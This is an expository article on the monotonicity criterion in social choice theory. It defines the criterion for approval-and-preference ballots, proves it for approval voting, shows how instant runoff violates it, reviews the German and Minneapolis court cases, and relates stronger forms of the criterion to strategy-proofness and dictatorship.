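# Monotonicity of voting rules: what it requires when a candidate is moved up a ballot, and which approval-and-preference rules satisfy it

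## What does monotonicity require when a candidate is moved up a ballot?

A voting rule is monotonic if moving a winning candidate up on some ballots, and changing nothing else, never makes that candidate lose. Most of the rules that social choice theorists discuss are monotonic. The best-known exception is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. Under this rule, a winner can lose because one more voter ranked it higher.

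The term "monotonicity" comes from mathematics, where a function is monotonically increasing if a larger input never gives a smaller output. Sanver and Zwicker (2006), in *One-way monotonicity as a form of strategy-proofness*, describe a loose analogue for voting, in which the result must not shift in the opposite direction when voters shift their ballots in one direction. The result may stay the same, just as such a function may stay flat, and under a sensible rule it often will, because nobody expects one changed ballot to overturn a large margin.

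Sanver and Zwicker suspect that this is the oldest monotonicity property, older than the modern revival of social choice theory, which they associate with Duncan Black's 1958 book. Systematic study of its failures began later. J. H. Smith showed in 1973 that every rule that scores the candidates and eliminates the weakest in each round violates it. Fishburn's *Monotonicity paradoxes in the theory of elections* (1982) presented further violations, and later authors usually trace the current definition to that article.

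### Ballots, profiles and winning sets

An election has a set of candidates, here a, b, c and d, and a set of voters who each cast one ballot. A ranked ballot puts the candidates in order from best to worst, as in a b c d. An approval ballot only separates the candidates whom the voter finds acceptable from the rest, with no order inside either group. Some rules ask for both kinds of information at once, and for these Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, use a ranking with a bar in it:

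a b | c d

In the ballot a b | c d, the bar is the approval line. This voter prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, and approves only a and b. A voter must rank every approved candidate above every disapproved one, but neither the ranking nor the approvals can be worked out from the other. The ballots a b | c d and a | b c d have the same ranking but different approvals, while a b | c d and b a | d c have the same approvals but different rankings.

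A profile is the full list of ballots cast in an election. A voting rule assigns a set of one or more winning candidates to every possible profile. The rule must allow several winners because ties can be unavoidable. For example, if one voter ranks a above b and the other ranks b above a, a rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike cannot choose between a and b.

The simplest rule for ballots with an approval line is approval voting, which elects the candidate with the most approvals and ignores the rankings.

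### Pairwise counts, Condorcet winners and top cycles

Rules that do use the rankings often start from pairwise counts. The pairwise count of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y. Brams and Sanver supply a convenient profile of eight voters:

- 3 voters: a b c | d
- 3 voters: d a c | b
- 2 voters: b d c | a

Each cell below gives the number of voters who prefer the row candidate to the column candidate. The last column gives the row candidate's approval total, the number of voters who place that candidate above the approval line.

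| | a | b | c | d | approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | – | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| **b** | 2 | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **c** | 2 | 3 | – | 3 | 8 |
| **d** | 5 | 3 | 5 | – | 5 |

A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others. This profile has none, because a beats b by 6 to 2, b beats d by 5 to 3, d beats a by 5 to 3, and all three beat c. The top cycle is the smallest group of candidates each of whom beats everyone outside the group by a majority, here a, b and d. When a Condorcet winner exists, the top cycle contains only that candidate.

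Approval voting elects c, whom all eight voters approve, although c loses every pairwise contest. A rule that elects only candidates in the top cycle would exclude c. Much of the literature on rules that combine approvals and preferences is about what to do in such cases.

### Raising a candidate

"Moving a candidate up" needs an exact meaning, above all about what happens to everyone else on the ballot. Sanver (2009), in *Approval as an Intrinsic Part of Preference*, supplies one for ballots with an approval line, using the word "lifting" for what is here called raising. Take an original profile R, a new profile R′ with the same voters, and a candidate x. The new profile raises x if all of the following hold for every voter:

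- x is still at least level with every rival that it was at least level with before;
- x is still strictly above every rival that it was strictly above before;
- if x was above the approval line, it still is;
- the other candidates and the approval line stand in exactly the same order among themselves as before.

The first two conditions are separate because Sanver lets voters rank candidates equally. For plain ranked ballots, the conditions are the same without the references to the approval line. A rule is monotonic if, whenever x is among the winners at R and R′ raises x, x is also among the winners at R′. Sanver chose this as the weakest monotonicity condition in the literature.

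The third kind of ballot in the profile above, b d c | a, is a good place to watch the definition at work, since a stands at the very bottom. Suppose the voter wants a in second place. The change breaks into small steps:

1. b d c | a becomes b d c a |, as a crosses the approval line.
2. b d c a | becomes b d a c |, as a passes c.
3. b d a c | becomes b a d c |, as a passes d.

On a ballot without ties, every raise is a series of steps that each move x past one rival or across the approval line. Approved candidates must rank above disapproved ones, which limits the order of the steps. Here, a cannot pass c, which the voter approves, until the voter also approves a. Candidates b, d and c keep their order and remain approved throughout.

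If both voters with this ballot make the change, a's approvals and its count over c both rise from 6 to 8. Its count over d rises from 3 to 5, and d's count over a drops from 5 to 3. The count of a over b stays at 6 because these two voters still rank b first. Candidate a now beats every other candidate, so it is the Condorcet winner. The contests among b, c and d are unchanged.

To prove that a rule is monotonic, it is enough to check the elementary steps, even when x is raised on several ballots at once. The voters can make their changes one after another, and if no single step ever removes x from the winning set, the whole sequence cannot either.

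For ballots that leave candidates out, Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, defines a separate condition called mono-append, which says that adding x at the end of a ballot that omitted it should not harm x. If a voter has listed only b and d, appending a gives b d a. Woodall assumes that voters prefer the candidates they list to those they omit, so a moves ahead of the omitted c but stays behind b and d. Some rules also treat the listed candidates as approved, and under those rules appending a makes it approved too. The condition is separate because a rule can satisfy it and still fail when a candidate already on the ballot is moved up, as instant runoff does.

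### Why the other candidates must stay where they are

The fourth condition in Sanver's definition may look like fussiness. A profile of fifteen voters from Woodall's article shows what it prevents:

- 3 voters each: a b c, b c a and c a b
- 2 voters each: a c b, b a c and c b a

The three candidates are in symmetric positions. By 8 votes to 7, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, so any rule that treats candidates alike must declare a three-way tie. Now suppose both b a c voters put a first. One writes a b c, which only raises a. The other writes a c b, which also moves c above b. Candidate c now beats both a and b by 8 to 7, so c is the Condorcet winner. Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner must drop a from the winning set, even though two voters moved a up and nobody moved it down.

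It would be odd to count this against the rule, because the extra vote for c over b made the difference, and that vote has nothing to do with a. Woodall defines a version of monotonicity that lets voters rearrange everything below the raised candidate, and proves that no rule can satisfy it and always elect the Condorcet winner if the rule treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike and rarely ends in ties. This version is therefore much more demanding than ordinary monotonicity, which many Condorcet rules satisfy.

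On ballots with an approval line, the same condition also requires the rivals' approvals to stay unchanged. A voter who starts to approve a may not stop approving c at the same time. This restriction matters little for approval voting, but it can decide the outcome under rules that first select the candidates with majority approval.

### Approval-monotonicity and rank-monotonicity

Brams and Sanver split monotonicity into two requirements. A rule is approval-monotonic if voters who approve one more candidate, without changing their other approvals, never hurt that candidate and may help it. It is rank-monotonic if the same holds for voters who raise a candidate in their ranking without reordering the others.

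Each elementary step up a ballot changes either the candidate's approval or its rank, but not both. Crossing the approval line changes only its approval, and passing a rival on the same side of the line changes only its rank. So, on ballots without tied rankings, a rule is monotonic in Sanver's sense if and only if neither kind of step ever turns the candidate from a winner into a loser. Separating the two is useful in proofs because approvals and rankings often enter a rule at different stages, so their effects can be followed separately.

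The words "may help" suggest more than Sanver's definition requires. A rule that always elects candidate a, whatever the ballots contain, is monotonic by that definition because no raise can remove a winner, yet no voter can help any candidate under it. Plain approval voting is a milder case, because approving a candidate can help it but raising it among the candidates a voter already approves has no effect.

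### The general form in pairwise counts

Three mathematicians in Barcelona state a broader version, which refers only to totals. In Camps, Mora and Saumell (2014), in *Choosing by Means of Approval-Preferential Voting*, the approval line becomes an extra option, the default option, which can stand for the status quo. Approving a candidate means preferring it to this option, and approval totals turn into ordinary pairwise counts. Write V(x, y) for the count of x over y. Suppose x wins, and the ballots then change in such a way that

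- every count V(x, z) rises or stays the same,
- every count V(z, x) falls or stays the same, and
- every count between two options other than x stays the same.

The general form of monotonicity requires that x still wins. Since z may be the default option, the first two conditions cover x's approvals and disapprovals.

Every raise on complete ballots changes the counts in this way, so a rule that satisfies the general form is monotonic in the ordinary sense. But a monotonic rule can violate the general form. Plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most first places, is monotonic because raising a candidate can only add to its first places and take first places away from others. Suppose two voters have ballots a b c and c b a. All pairwise counts are 1 to 1, and a and c tie. If the voters switch to a c b and b c a, the counts are still 1 to 1, but now a and b tie and c loses,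 which violates the general form. The general form is a fair test only for rules that work from the pairwise counts alone, which is how Camps and colleagues use it.

Camps and colleagues note that, with incomplete ballots, in some settings one should not compare the candidates a voter lists with those the voter omits. A ballot listing b and d then adds nothing to the count of b over a. If the voter then adds a at the end, b and d each gain a vote over a. The voter now approves a but has also added to the counts against it, so the general form gives no guarantee. Whether adding a name at the end counts as raising that candidate depends on how election officials interpret an omission.

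### Ties and the fate of other candidates

Sanver's condition requires only that x remain in the winning set. A sole winner may become a tied winner after voters raise it, and a different rival may join the tie. The condition also implies that if voters lower a losing candidate and change nothing else, that candidate cannot become a winner, but it places no other restriction on losers.

Woodall measures harm by the probability of election, with ties broken by an even lottery. On that measure a sole winner who falls into a two-way tie has suffered harm, because its chance has dropped from 1 to one half. Bezalel Peleg, whose work Sanver lists among the alternatives, went further and required that no new candidate enter the winning set when voters raise a winner. The versions come apart as follows when voters raise a:

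| Winning set before and after | Sanver | Woodall | Peleg |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} to {a} | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| {a} to {a, b} | allowed | violation | violation |
| {a, b} to {a, c} | allowed | allowed | violation |
| {a, b} to {b} | violation | violation | violation |

*Monotonicity properties and their adaptation to irresolute social choice rules* (Sanver and Zwicker, 2012) compares three general methods of restating such properties for rules with ties. The first extends voters' preferences from single candidates to whole winning sets, the second breaks ties by a fixed order of the candidates, and the third rephrases each property so that it involves only two candidates at a time. The three methods give the same result for some related properties, but for monotonicity the first can give a different result from the other two, and may not make sense at all.

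Peleg's condition matters when ties are broken by a fixed order. Suppose the winning set changes from {a, b} to {a, c} when voters raise a, and an official breaks ties in the order c, a, b. Candidate a wins before the raise and loses after it. Sanver's condition allows this change, but the election as run is not monotonic. Peleg's condition rules it out because the new winning set must contain a and no new candidates, so if a came first in the old set, it also comes first in the new one. Conversely, if a new candidate d joined the winning set, a would lose after the raise under an order with d first and a second. If a dropped out, it would lose under an order with a first. A rule therefore satisfies Peleg's condition exactly when it is monotonic under every fixed order for breaking ties.

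### Why approval voting is monotonic

Approval voting has the easiest monotonicity proof of all the rules that accept ballots with an approval line. Suppose x wins and some voters then raise x. Let n(x) be the number of voters who approve x before the change and n′(x) the number afterwards. Since x wins before the change, n(x) ≥ n(y) for every rival y.

No voter who approved x has stopped doing so, by the third condition in Sanver's definition, and some may have started. Hence n′(x) ≥ n(x). Every rival stands on the same side of the approval line as before on every ballot, by the fourth condition, and hence n′(y) = n(y). Putting these together,

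n′(x) ≥ n(x) ≥ n(y) = n′(y),

so x still has at least as many approvals as anyone else, and wins. Sanver leaves this argument to the reader.

The stricter versions follow from the same chain of inequalities. If a rival y ties with x after the raise, then n′(x) = n′(y), so every inequality in the chain is an equality. This means y had already tied with x and x has gained no approvals. Therefore no new candidate can join the winning set, and one additional approval makes x the sole winner. In the eight-voter profile, adding two approvals for a ties it with c at 8. Candidate c goes from sole winner to tied winner, which is consistent with monotonicity because the voters raised a, not c.

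Some ballots let voters approve a candidate, disapprove it, or do neither. For these ballots, Camps and colleagues elect the candidate with the largest surplus of approvals over disapprovals. Raising x can only add to its approvals and reduce its disapprovals, and it does not change any rival's surplus, so the same proof applies. The proof works for any rule that elects the highest scorer, as long as raising x never lowers x's score or increases a rival's. The Borda count is one such rule. With four candidates, it gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last. Each time x passes a rival, x gains one point and the rival loses one.

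## Why should moving a candidate up never hurt it?

A voter who moves a candidate up a ballot gives it at least as much support as before. Elections exist to turn support into victory, so extra support should help a candidate or, at worst, make no difference. A winner should therefore still win after some voters move it up. Kenneth Arrow, whose *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) founded modern social choice theory, made a similar condition one of his basic requirements. He explained that the aim was to describe social welfare, "not some sort of illfare".

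The conclusion follows from the premises. Anyone who wants to keep a non-monotonic rule must therefore reject a premise or show that violating monotonicity does little harm, and critics have tried both.

### Does a higher place mean more support?

Moving a candidate x up a ballot expresses more support for x on that ballot, almost by definition, because every rival that was below x stays below it and no comparison turns against x. The voter may not actually support x, however. People sometimes vote for a weak opponent to help it into a runoff against their real favourite.

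Austen-Smith and Banks (1991), in *Monotonicity in Electoral Systems*, raise a more general objection. They consider the whole process that leads from voters' preferences, through votes and seats, to the policy the legislature adopts. They argue that monotonicity is then a "nonissue", because either every electoral system is monotonic or none is, depending on how individuals are assumed to make decisions. If so, monotonicity gives no reason to prefer one electoral rule to another as a way to get a representative legislature.

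This limits what the condition can guarantee. A candidate who becomes more popular may not do better under a monotonic rule, since voters may also change their ballots in other ways. But Austen-Smith and Banks ask how policy responds to preferences, whereas the condition defined above concerns how the winner responds to ballots. Plurality voting satisfies it and instant runoff violates it under any theory of voter behaviour. Election officials have only the ballots, and they have to read a higher place as support.

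### Does the extra support cause the defeat?

A critic can agree that support should never count against a candidate but deny that it does under instant runoff. The Minnesota Supreme Court gave a version of this defence in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. City of Minneapolis* (2009). Suppose x gains first places from voters who used to put y first. Candidate y now has too few votes to outlast z, so x faces z, the stronger opponent, in the last round. In the court's view, x's votes count in full in every round, and x loses only because the relative strength of the other candidates has changed.

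It is true that x loses because it meets z instead of y, but this does not justify the result. Every monotonicity failure works through the other candidates, since x can lose only if the rule puts somebody else ahead, so the same argument would justify all of them. And x meets z instead of y only because voters moved x up, since nothing else on the ballots has changed.

### A real election has only one set of ballots

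Camps and colleagues argue that a failure of monotonicity is evidence that the result was wrong before the change, after it, or both. They are answering the possible objection that monotonicity has no practical importance because nobody holds the same election twice with a few ballots altered.

Suppose x wins at a profile R but loses at R′, which is R with x moved up on some ballots. The move leaves x's case against every rival at least as good as before and doesn't change the rivals' cases against each other. So if x deserved to win at R, it also deserves to win at R′, and if it deserves to lose at R′, it also deserved to lose at R. At least one of the two results is therefore wrong.

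This reply relies on the second premise, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects it. It also does not show which of the two results is wrong. The result that occurred may be the correct one, so a monotonicity failure gives the loser of a particular election only weak grounds for complaint. The argument is a stronger reason not to adopt the rule, because a legislature chooses a rule before seeing any ballots and so in effect chooses the results for all profiles at once.

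### Failures that voters cannot foresee

Another defence is that the failures are harmless because voters cannot predict them. To benefit from ranking a favourite lower, a voter would need to know a great deal about the other ballots. Without that knowledge, the failure looks like bad luck, and nobody has a reason to vote insincerely.

Germany has tested this defence in its parliament and in court. In Bundestag elections, each voter casts a first vote for a constituency candidate and a second vote for a party list. Under the law in force until December 2011, the second votes fixed how many seats a party earned, and a further calculation divided these among its lists in the *Länder*, the federal states. A party that won more constituencies in a state than its share there kept the extra seats, known as overhang seats. A party could therefore lose a seat by gaining second votes. The added votes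 could shift a seat from a state where the party needed it to one where the new entitlement added nothing because the party already had overhang seats.

In Germany's 2005 election, voters in one Dresden constituency could foresee that extra votes might lose their party a seat. They voted two weeks after the rest of the country because a candidate had died, so they already knew the other results. If the Christian Democrats (CDU) had won more than 41,226 second votes there, they would have gained an eleventh list seat in Saxony but lost their third seat in Saarland. The eleventh list seat was worthless to them because they had already won 13 constituencies in Saxony. They received 38,208 second votes, down from 49,638 in 2002, and kept the seat in Saarland.

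The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the law on 3 July 2008. According to its press release (2008), the Social Democrats would have won one more seat if they had received about 19,500 fewer second votes in Hamburg. The judges held that this "negative voting weight" violated the equality of elections, since a vote must be able to have a positive effect for the party that receives it. They accepted that a vote may have no effect, as often happens under majority voting, but not that it may work against the voter's goal. They held that the effect also violated the directness of elections, because voters could not tell whether they were helping their party or hurting it. According to Pehle (2008), in *Die Bundestagswahlen von 2005 und 2009*, the ruling was meant to ensure that people could no longer harm a party by voting for it.

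The court left the sitting parliament in place, let the old rules apply for a transitional period and gave the legislature until 30 June 2011 to repair the law. The new law did not fix the problem. It made the number of seats in each state depend on turnout, so additional voters for one party could bring the state a seat that went to a competitor. The court struck it down. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *New procedure for allocating delegates' seats in the German Bundestag unconstitutional* (2012), it does not matter that nobody can predict the effect in a particular case or that individual voters can hardly influence it, because objectively arbitrary results are enough to make democratic competition look paradoxical. The judges would tolerate only rare and unavoidable exceptions.

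That seems the right answer to the defence from ignorance. Voters will not be tempted to exploit a failure they cannot foresee, but their ignorance does not make the result any more correct.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld a later version of the law by five votes to three. *The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional* (2023), published by the court, explains that under this version a party that won more second votes could lose an overhang seat, but would gain an ordinary seat in its place, so its total would stay the same. Monotonicity likewise allows additional support to make no difference, as long as it does no harm. The German cases concern a party's seats rather than a single winner, but the principle is the same as in the argument above.

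### What defenders of instant runoff put first

The remaining defence is that monotonicity is one good property among several, and that instant runoff has others that matter more. The best-documented example is Minneapolis, where voters chose instant runoff for city elections in November 2006 by 65 percent to 35. The Minnesota Voters Alliance and six voters sued before the first election under the new rule, arguing among other things that a system in which support can hurt a candidate burdens the right to vote. Both sides agreed that the system was non-monotonic.

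The city and FairVote Minnesota, an organisation that supports instant runoff, said it would let voters go to the polls once instead of twice, raise turnout, and lead candidates who wanted second choices to campaign less divisively. They also said that winners would have majority support and that minor candidates would no longer act as spoilers. Most of these are arguments for ranked ballots in general. A city that counted the same ballots by a monotonic rule, such as the Borda count, would also hold one election instead of two and give candidates a reason to seek second choices.

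The court's discussion of an older case shows an advantage more specific to instant runoff. In *Brown v. Smallwood* (1915), the same court had struck down a system used in Duluth. Officials there counted first choices, added second choices if nobody had a majority, and then added all further choices if there was still no majority. This system is close to fallback voting, and it is monotonic, because raising a candidate never lowers its total or raises a rival's at any stage. But a voter's second choice could help to defeat the voter's first choice. That cannot happen under instant runoff, which counts a later choice only after the earlier one is eliminated. Woodall calls this property later-no-harm.

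So Minnesota rejected a monotonic system partly because supporting a second candidate could hurt the first, but accepted a system under which supporting a candidate can hurt that same candidate. One can defend this preference on the grounds that every voter who considers marking a second choice faces the first problem, while the second arises only when a small shift in votes could change the order of elimination. The strength of this defence depends largely on how often that happens in real elections.

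The defendants in Minneapolis also appealed to Arrow's theorem, under which no ranked voting system can satisfy all of a short list of desirable conditions. They argued that because every system violates at least one condition, no single condition can be a constitutional requirement. This inference is weak, because conditions that cannot all be satisfied together may each be easy to satisfy alone. Plurality voting satisfies monotonicity, as the challengers pointed out, and so does the Borda count.

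The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the system on 11 June 2009. The court found it "disconcerting" that voters cannot be sure their vote will help their candidate, but added that any system that narrows a field of three or more has this potential, including the city's old primary. This is true of the primary but not of every such system. A rule that narrows the field to the top cycle and then elects the most approved candidate in it is monotonic, because raising a member of the top cycle cannot remove it from the cycle, bring anyone new in, or change its rivals' approvals.

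The legal result depended on the challengers having attacked the law before anyone had used it. They therefore had to show that it was unconstitutional in every application, and they offered no evidence of how often the failure would occur. The court concluded that any burden on the right to vote was minimal. It did not rule on what should follow if a raised candidate actually lost an election.

### Maskin monotonicity

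The argument from impossibility does count against a much stronger condition, Maskin monotonicity, also called strong monotonicity and named after the economist Eric Maskin. It requires a winner x to keep winning as long as no voter moves a candidate from below x to above it, even if voters reorder the other candidates on either side of x. Ordinary monotonicity guarantees this only when the other candidates stay in the same order.

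Plurality voting shows the difference. Take nine voters:

- 4 voters: a b c
- 3 voters: b c a
- 2 voters: c b a

Candidate a wins with four first places. If the last two voters switch to b c a, then b wins with five. No voter has changed a comparison involving a, so this violates Maskin monotonicity. It does not violate ordinary monotonicity, because the voters moved b and left a where it was.

Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that, for rules that always elect exactly one candidate and accept every possible ranking, Maskin monotonicity is equivalent to strategy-proofness. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by casting an untruthful ballot.

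One direction has a short proof. Suppose a voter prefers t to s, and s wins if they cast their true ballot, but t would win if they cast a certain false one. Let this voter cast a third ballot, with t first and s second. Compared with the true ballot, no candidate has moved from below s to above it, so s must win. Compared with the false ballot, no candidate has moved above t, so t must win. They cannot both win, so no such voter exists.

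For the other direction, suppose the rule is strategy-proof and one voter's change of ballot switches the winner from s to t. The old ballot must have ranked s above t, or a voter with those preferences would gain by submitting the new one. By the same argument in reverse, the new ballot must rank t above s. So t has moved from below s to above it, and Maskin monotonicity allows the winner to change.

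### Why the strong form leads to dictatorship

Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) had already proved that a strategy-proof rule under which at least three candidates can win is a dictatorship: one voter's first choice always wins. By the equivalence, the same holds for Maskin monotonic rules. A direct proof shows why. Assume there are at least three candidates and each wins at some profile. A group of voters can *force* a candidate if that candidate wins whenever all members put it first, however the other voters vote.

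1. **If everyone prefers b to c, then c does not win.** Candidate b wins at some profile. Move b to the top of every ballot there, and b still wins. By Maskin monotonicity, b then wins at every profile where all voters put it first. Now suppose c won while everyone preferred b to c. Moving b to the top everywhere puts nobody new above c, so c would still win, although all voters now have b first.

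2. **In any two-bloc contest, one bloc can force its candidate.** Split the voters into blocs G and H. Let G vote a b and H vote b a, with everyone else ranked below. By step 1, a or b wins. Say it is a. Now let H move a to the very bottom. The others are still below b on every ballot, so the winner is still a or b. It cannot be b, because b has the same candidates above it as before and would already have won then. So a wins with G putting it first and H putting it last. Any other profile in which G puts a first is at least as good for a, so G can force a.

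3. **That bloc can force every candidate.** Let c be any third candidate, and let G vote c b and H vote b c. If b won, H could force b by step 2. But G can force a, so if G put a first and H put b first, both would have to win. Hence c wins and G can force c. The contest of b c against c b shows in the same way that G can force b. This step needs a third candidate. With only two, simple majority rule is Maskin monotonic and nobody is a dictator.

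4. **The smallest such group has one member.** All voters together can force any candidate. Take the smallest group that can do so, and suppose it has two or more members. Divide it into D and E, and call the remaining voters F. Neither D nor E can force every candidate alone, so by step 3 the voters outside D can, and so can the voters outside E. Let D vote a b c, E vote b c a and F vote c a b, with any other candidates below. If a group that can force every candidate prefers one candidate to another, the second cannot win, for the reason given in step 1. D and E prefer b to c, E and F prefer c to a, and D and F prefer a to b. Nobody can win, which is impossible.

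The profile in the last step is a Condorcet cycle, like the earlier eight-voter example. The strong form breaks down on this cycle because it makes the winner depend on very little besides how voters rank each pair of candidates separately.

Ordinary monotonicity does not imply dictatorship. Plurality voting with ties broken in a fixed order satisfies it, elects exactly one candidate, lets every candidate win at some profile, and has no dictator when there are three or more voters. Under ordinary monotonicity, the proof fails once it relies on moving candidates other than the winner. Step 2, for example, concludes that a wins however the members of G rearrange the candidates below a, which ordinary monotonicity does not guarantee.

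The dictatorship result also depends on voters being free to submit any ranking. *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness* (2013) extends the Muller-Satterthwaite equivalence to some restricted sets of rankings. For example, if candidates are ordered from left to right and each voter prefers closer candidates on either side of their favourite, electing the median voter's favourite is strategy-proof and no voter is a dictator.

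### One-way monotonicity

Sanver and Zwicker look for a condition between one that nearly every rule satisfies and one that no reasonable rule satisfies, so that it separates the rules in use more evenly. They consider a single voter who switches the winner from s to t by changing their ballot, and ask which changes should be able to do this.

| Condition | Changes of ballot that may switch the winner from s to t |
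|---|---|
| Maskin | only those that move some candidate from below s to above s |
| One-way | all except those that move s from below t to above t |
| Ordinary | all except those that move s up and change nothing else |

One-way monotonicity applies even if the voter rearranges the other candidates at the same time, and it compares only the old winner with the new one. If the voter switches from preferring t to preferring s, the winner should not change from s to t.

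The condition also restricts strategic voting. Suppose a voter prefers t to s, and replacing the true ballot P with a false ballot P′ changes the winner from s to t. Under a one-way monotonic rule, P′ must also rank t above s. A voter whose true ranking is P′ would therefore get the better result by voting sincerely and the worse one by casting P. Sanver and Zwicker regard the manipulation as a side effect of responding properly to voters with different opinions.

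Every rule that awards points by ballot position satisfies the condition. If a voter who ranked t above s now ranks s above t, that voter gave s no more points than t before and gives s no fewer than t now, so the change cannot reduce s's lead over t. If s was ahead of t, it stays ahead, and t cannot become the winner.

Instant runoff fails, and so does every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, once there are four or more candidates and enough voters. Those Condorcet rules fail even a much weaker version, which requires only that no voter get a better result by completely reversing a sincere ranking. Sanver and Zwicker derive this by adapting an argument about participation, the requirement that no voter do better by not voting.

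Maskin monotonicity implies both one-way monotonicity and the ordinary condition, but neither of those implies the other, despite one-way monotonicity's place in the table. The Copeland rule, which elects the candidate with the most pairwise victories, satisfies the ordinary condition when a fixed order breaks ties, but fails the one-way condition with four or more candidates. Sanver and Zwicker construct a rule for two voters and three candidates that satisfies the one-way condition but fails the ordinary one. Under their rule, s wins if both vote a t s, but a wins if one of them raises s by switching to a s t. The one-way condition still holds because the new winner a was above s on both ballots.

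The one-way condition is harder to justify than the ordinary one. When several candidates move at once, a defender of Condorcet rules can attribute the change of winner to the other moves. In Woodall's fifteen-voter profile, for example, an extra vote for c over b made c the Condorcet winner. That explanation is unavailable under the ordinary condition, where only one candidate moves.

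## Which common ranked procedures fail, and why?

Instant runoff violates even the ordinary condition, and seventeen voters are enough to show it:

- 6 voters: a b c
- 5 voters: c a b
- 4 voters: b c a
- 2 voters: b a c

Candidates a and b have six first places each and c has five, so c drops out. Its five ballots go to a, which beats b by 11 to 6. Now suppose the two voters who ranked the candidates b a c move a into first place. Candidate a then has eight first places, c has five, and b has four, so b drops out. Its four ballots go to c, which beats a by 9 to 8, so a loses because two voters ranked it higher.

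### How extra first places can hurt

The Minnesota Supreme Court described this mechanism. Candidate a takes its two extra first places from b, the rival it can beat. Without them b falls behind c, so a faces c, which a majority of 9 to 8 preferred to a all along.

The result depends on whose ballots the extra support comes from. If some of the c a b voters had moved a to the top instead, c would have dropped out with even fewer votes, and a would still have met b. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, which defends instant runoff while setting out its flaws, writes that in general the danger arises when the winner relies on transfers from one rival and gains votes at the expense of the other.

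The two voters can also make their changes one at a time. After the first change, a has seven first places and b and c have five each. If c drops out, a wins by 12 to 5, and if b drops out, c wins by 9 to 8, so a and c are both in the winning set. The second change removes a from that set.

Many countries elect their presidents by a two-round plurality system, in which the two candidates with the most votes go on to a second round if nobody wins outright. With three candidates, this system elects the same winner as instant runoff if voters keep the same preferences between rounds, so it fails monotonicity on the same seventeen ballots. With more candidates, the two rules can elect different people, but both can still fail monotonicity.

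The seventeen ballots contain a cycle, since a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A cycle is not necessary, however. Felsenthal (2010), in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, gives another profile of seventeen voters:

- 3 voters: a b c
- 2 voters: a c b
- 4 voters: b a c
- 2 voters: b c a
- 4 voters: c a b
- 2 voters: c b a

Here a is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival 9 to 8, but it has only five first places and is eliminated. Candidate b then beats c 9 to 8. If the two c b a voters raise b to first place, c is eliminated instead, and a beats b 9 to 8. Anyone who thinks a Condorcet winner should win will see the first result as the mistake, which raising b happened to correct.

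### Winners made to lose and losers made to win

In the first seventeen-voter example, raising a winner makes it lose. A losing candidate can also win because some voters lowered it. Reversing any example of one kind gives an example of the other. Here, c wins with the changed ballots, but if two a b c voters then move a down to second place, a wins.

A rule therefore allows both kinds of failure or neither. The distinction matters for a particular election, because the original ballots are fixed. In some elections voters could have made the winner lose by ranking it higher, in some they could have made a loser win by ranking it lower, and in a few they could have done either. Either is possible, for example, when 30 of 100 voters rank a b c, 43 rank b c a and 27 rank c a b.

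| Ballots | First places of a, b, c | Drops out | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| As cast | 30, 43, 27 | c | a beats b, 57 to 43 |
| 17 of the b c a voters change to a b c | 47, 26, 27 | b | c beats a, 53 to 47 |
| 4 of the b c a voters change to c b a | 30, 39, 31 | a | b beats c, 69 to 31 |

In the second row the winner a loses because voters raised it. In the third row the runner-up b wins because voters lowered it.

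### The exact conditions with three candidates

Morton, building on earlier work by Lepelley and co-authors, derives necessary and sufficient conditions for both kinds of failure under instant runoff. Morton states them in terms of how far each candidate falls short of a majority, but they can be put more simply. Let a be the winner, b the runner-up and c the candidate eliminated first, and suppose there are enough voters that ties and rounding don't matter.

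Raising a can make it lose if and only if

1. c has more than a quarter of the first places, and
2. a majority prefers c to a.

The first condition, that c has more than a quarter of the votes, comes from the elimination. For the outcome to change, b must fall behind c, and a must stay below half of the votes or it wins at once. Then b and c together have more than half, so c, as the larger of the two, has more than a quarter. The second condition, that a majority already prefers c to a, comes from the new final, since raising a cannot make any voter prefer c to a.

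The two conditions are also sufficient. Let b's supporters move a to the top, starting with the b a c voters, until b is just behind c. If the b a c voters are enough, no voter's preference between a and c has changed, so c wins the final. If they are not, every ballot b still has reads b c a and goes to c, which then has almost twice its original share, more than half of the votes.

Since a beats b and c beats a, every such election either has a cycle or has c as its Condorcet winner. In the seventeen-voter example, c has 5 of the 17 first places (29 percent) and beats a by one vote.

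For a loser to win by being lowered, the loser has to be b. Its supporters must give first places to c until a drops out. This can succeed only if

1. a has less than a third of the first places, and
2. a's first places and the a c b ballots, added together, come to less than half of the voters.

The transfer must be larger than a's lead over c, so that c overtakes a, and smaller than b's lead over a, so that b stays in the race. If A, B and C are the candidates' shares of first places, these conditions require A − C < B − A, or 2A < B + C. Since the shares add up to 1, A must be below one third. The second condition ensures that b wins the new final. Candidate c enters it with slightly more first places than a had and also receives the a c b ballots.

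Morton lets voters who switch their first choice from b to c also rearrange their lower choices. Under the definition of monotonicity, they may only lower b, so they must be voters who ranked b first, c second and a third. A third condition is then necessary, that the number of these voters exceeds a's lead over c.

### Smith's theorem

Instant runoff belongs to a large family of rules that give points for each position on the ballot, eliminate the candidate with the lowest total, recalculate the totals for those who remain, and repeat until one is left. Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, proved that every such rule violates monotonicity when there are three or more candidates.

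With three candidates, one can always set the scale so that a first place is worth 1 point, a last place 0, and a second place some value t between 0 and 1. Instant runoff has t = 0. A rule that repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places has t = 1, and elimination by Borda count has t = ½. Smith found a single profile of 37 voters that works for every t:

- 10 voters: a b c
- 9 voters: b c a
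- 8 voters: c a b
- 4 voters: a c b
- 3 voters: b a c
- 3 voters: c b a

If a moves up one place on each of the last six ballots, b a c becomes a b c and c b a becomes c a b.

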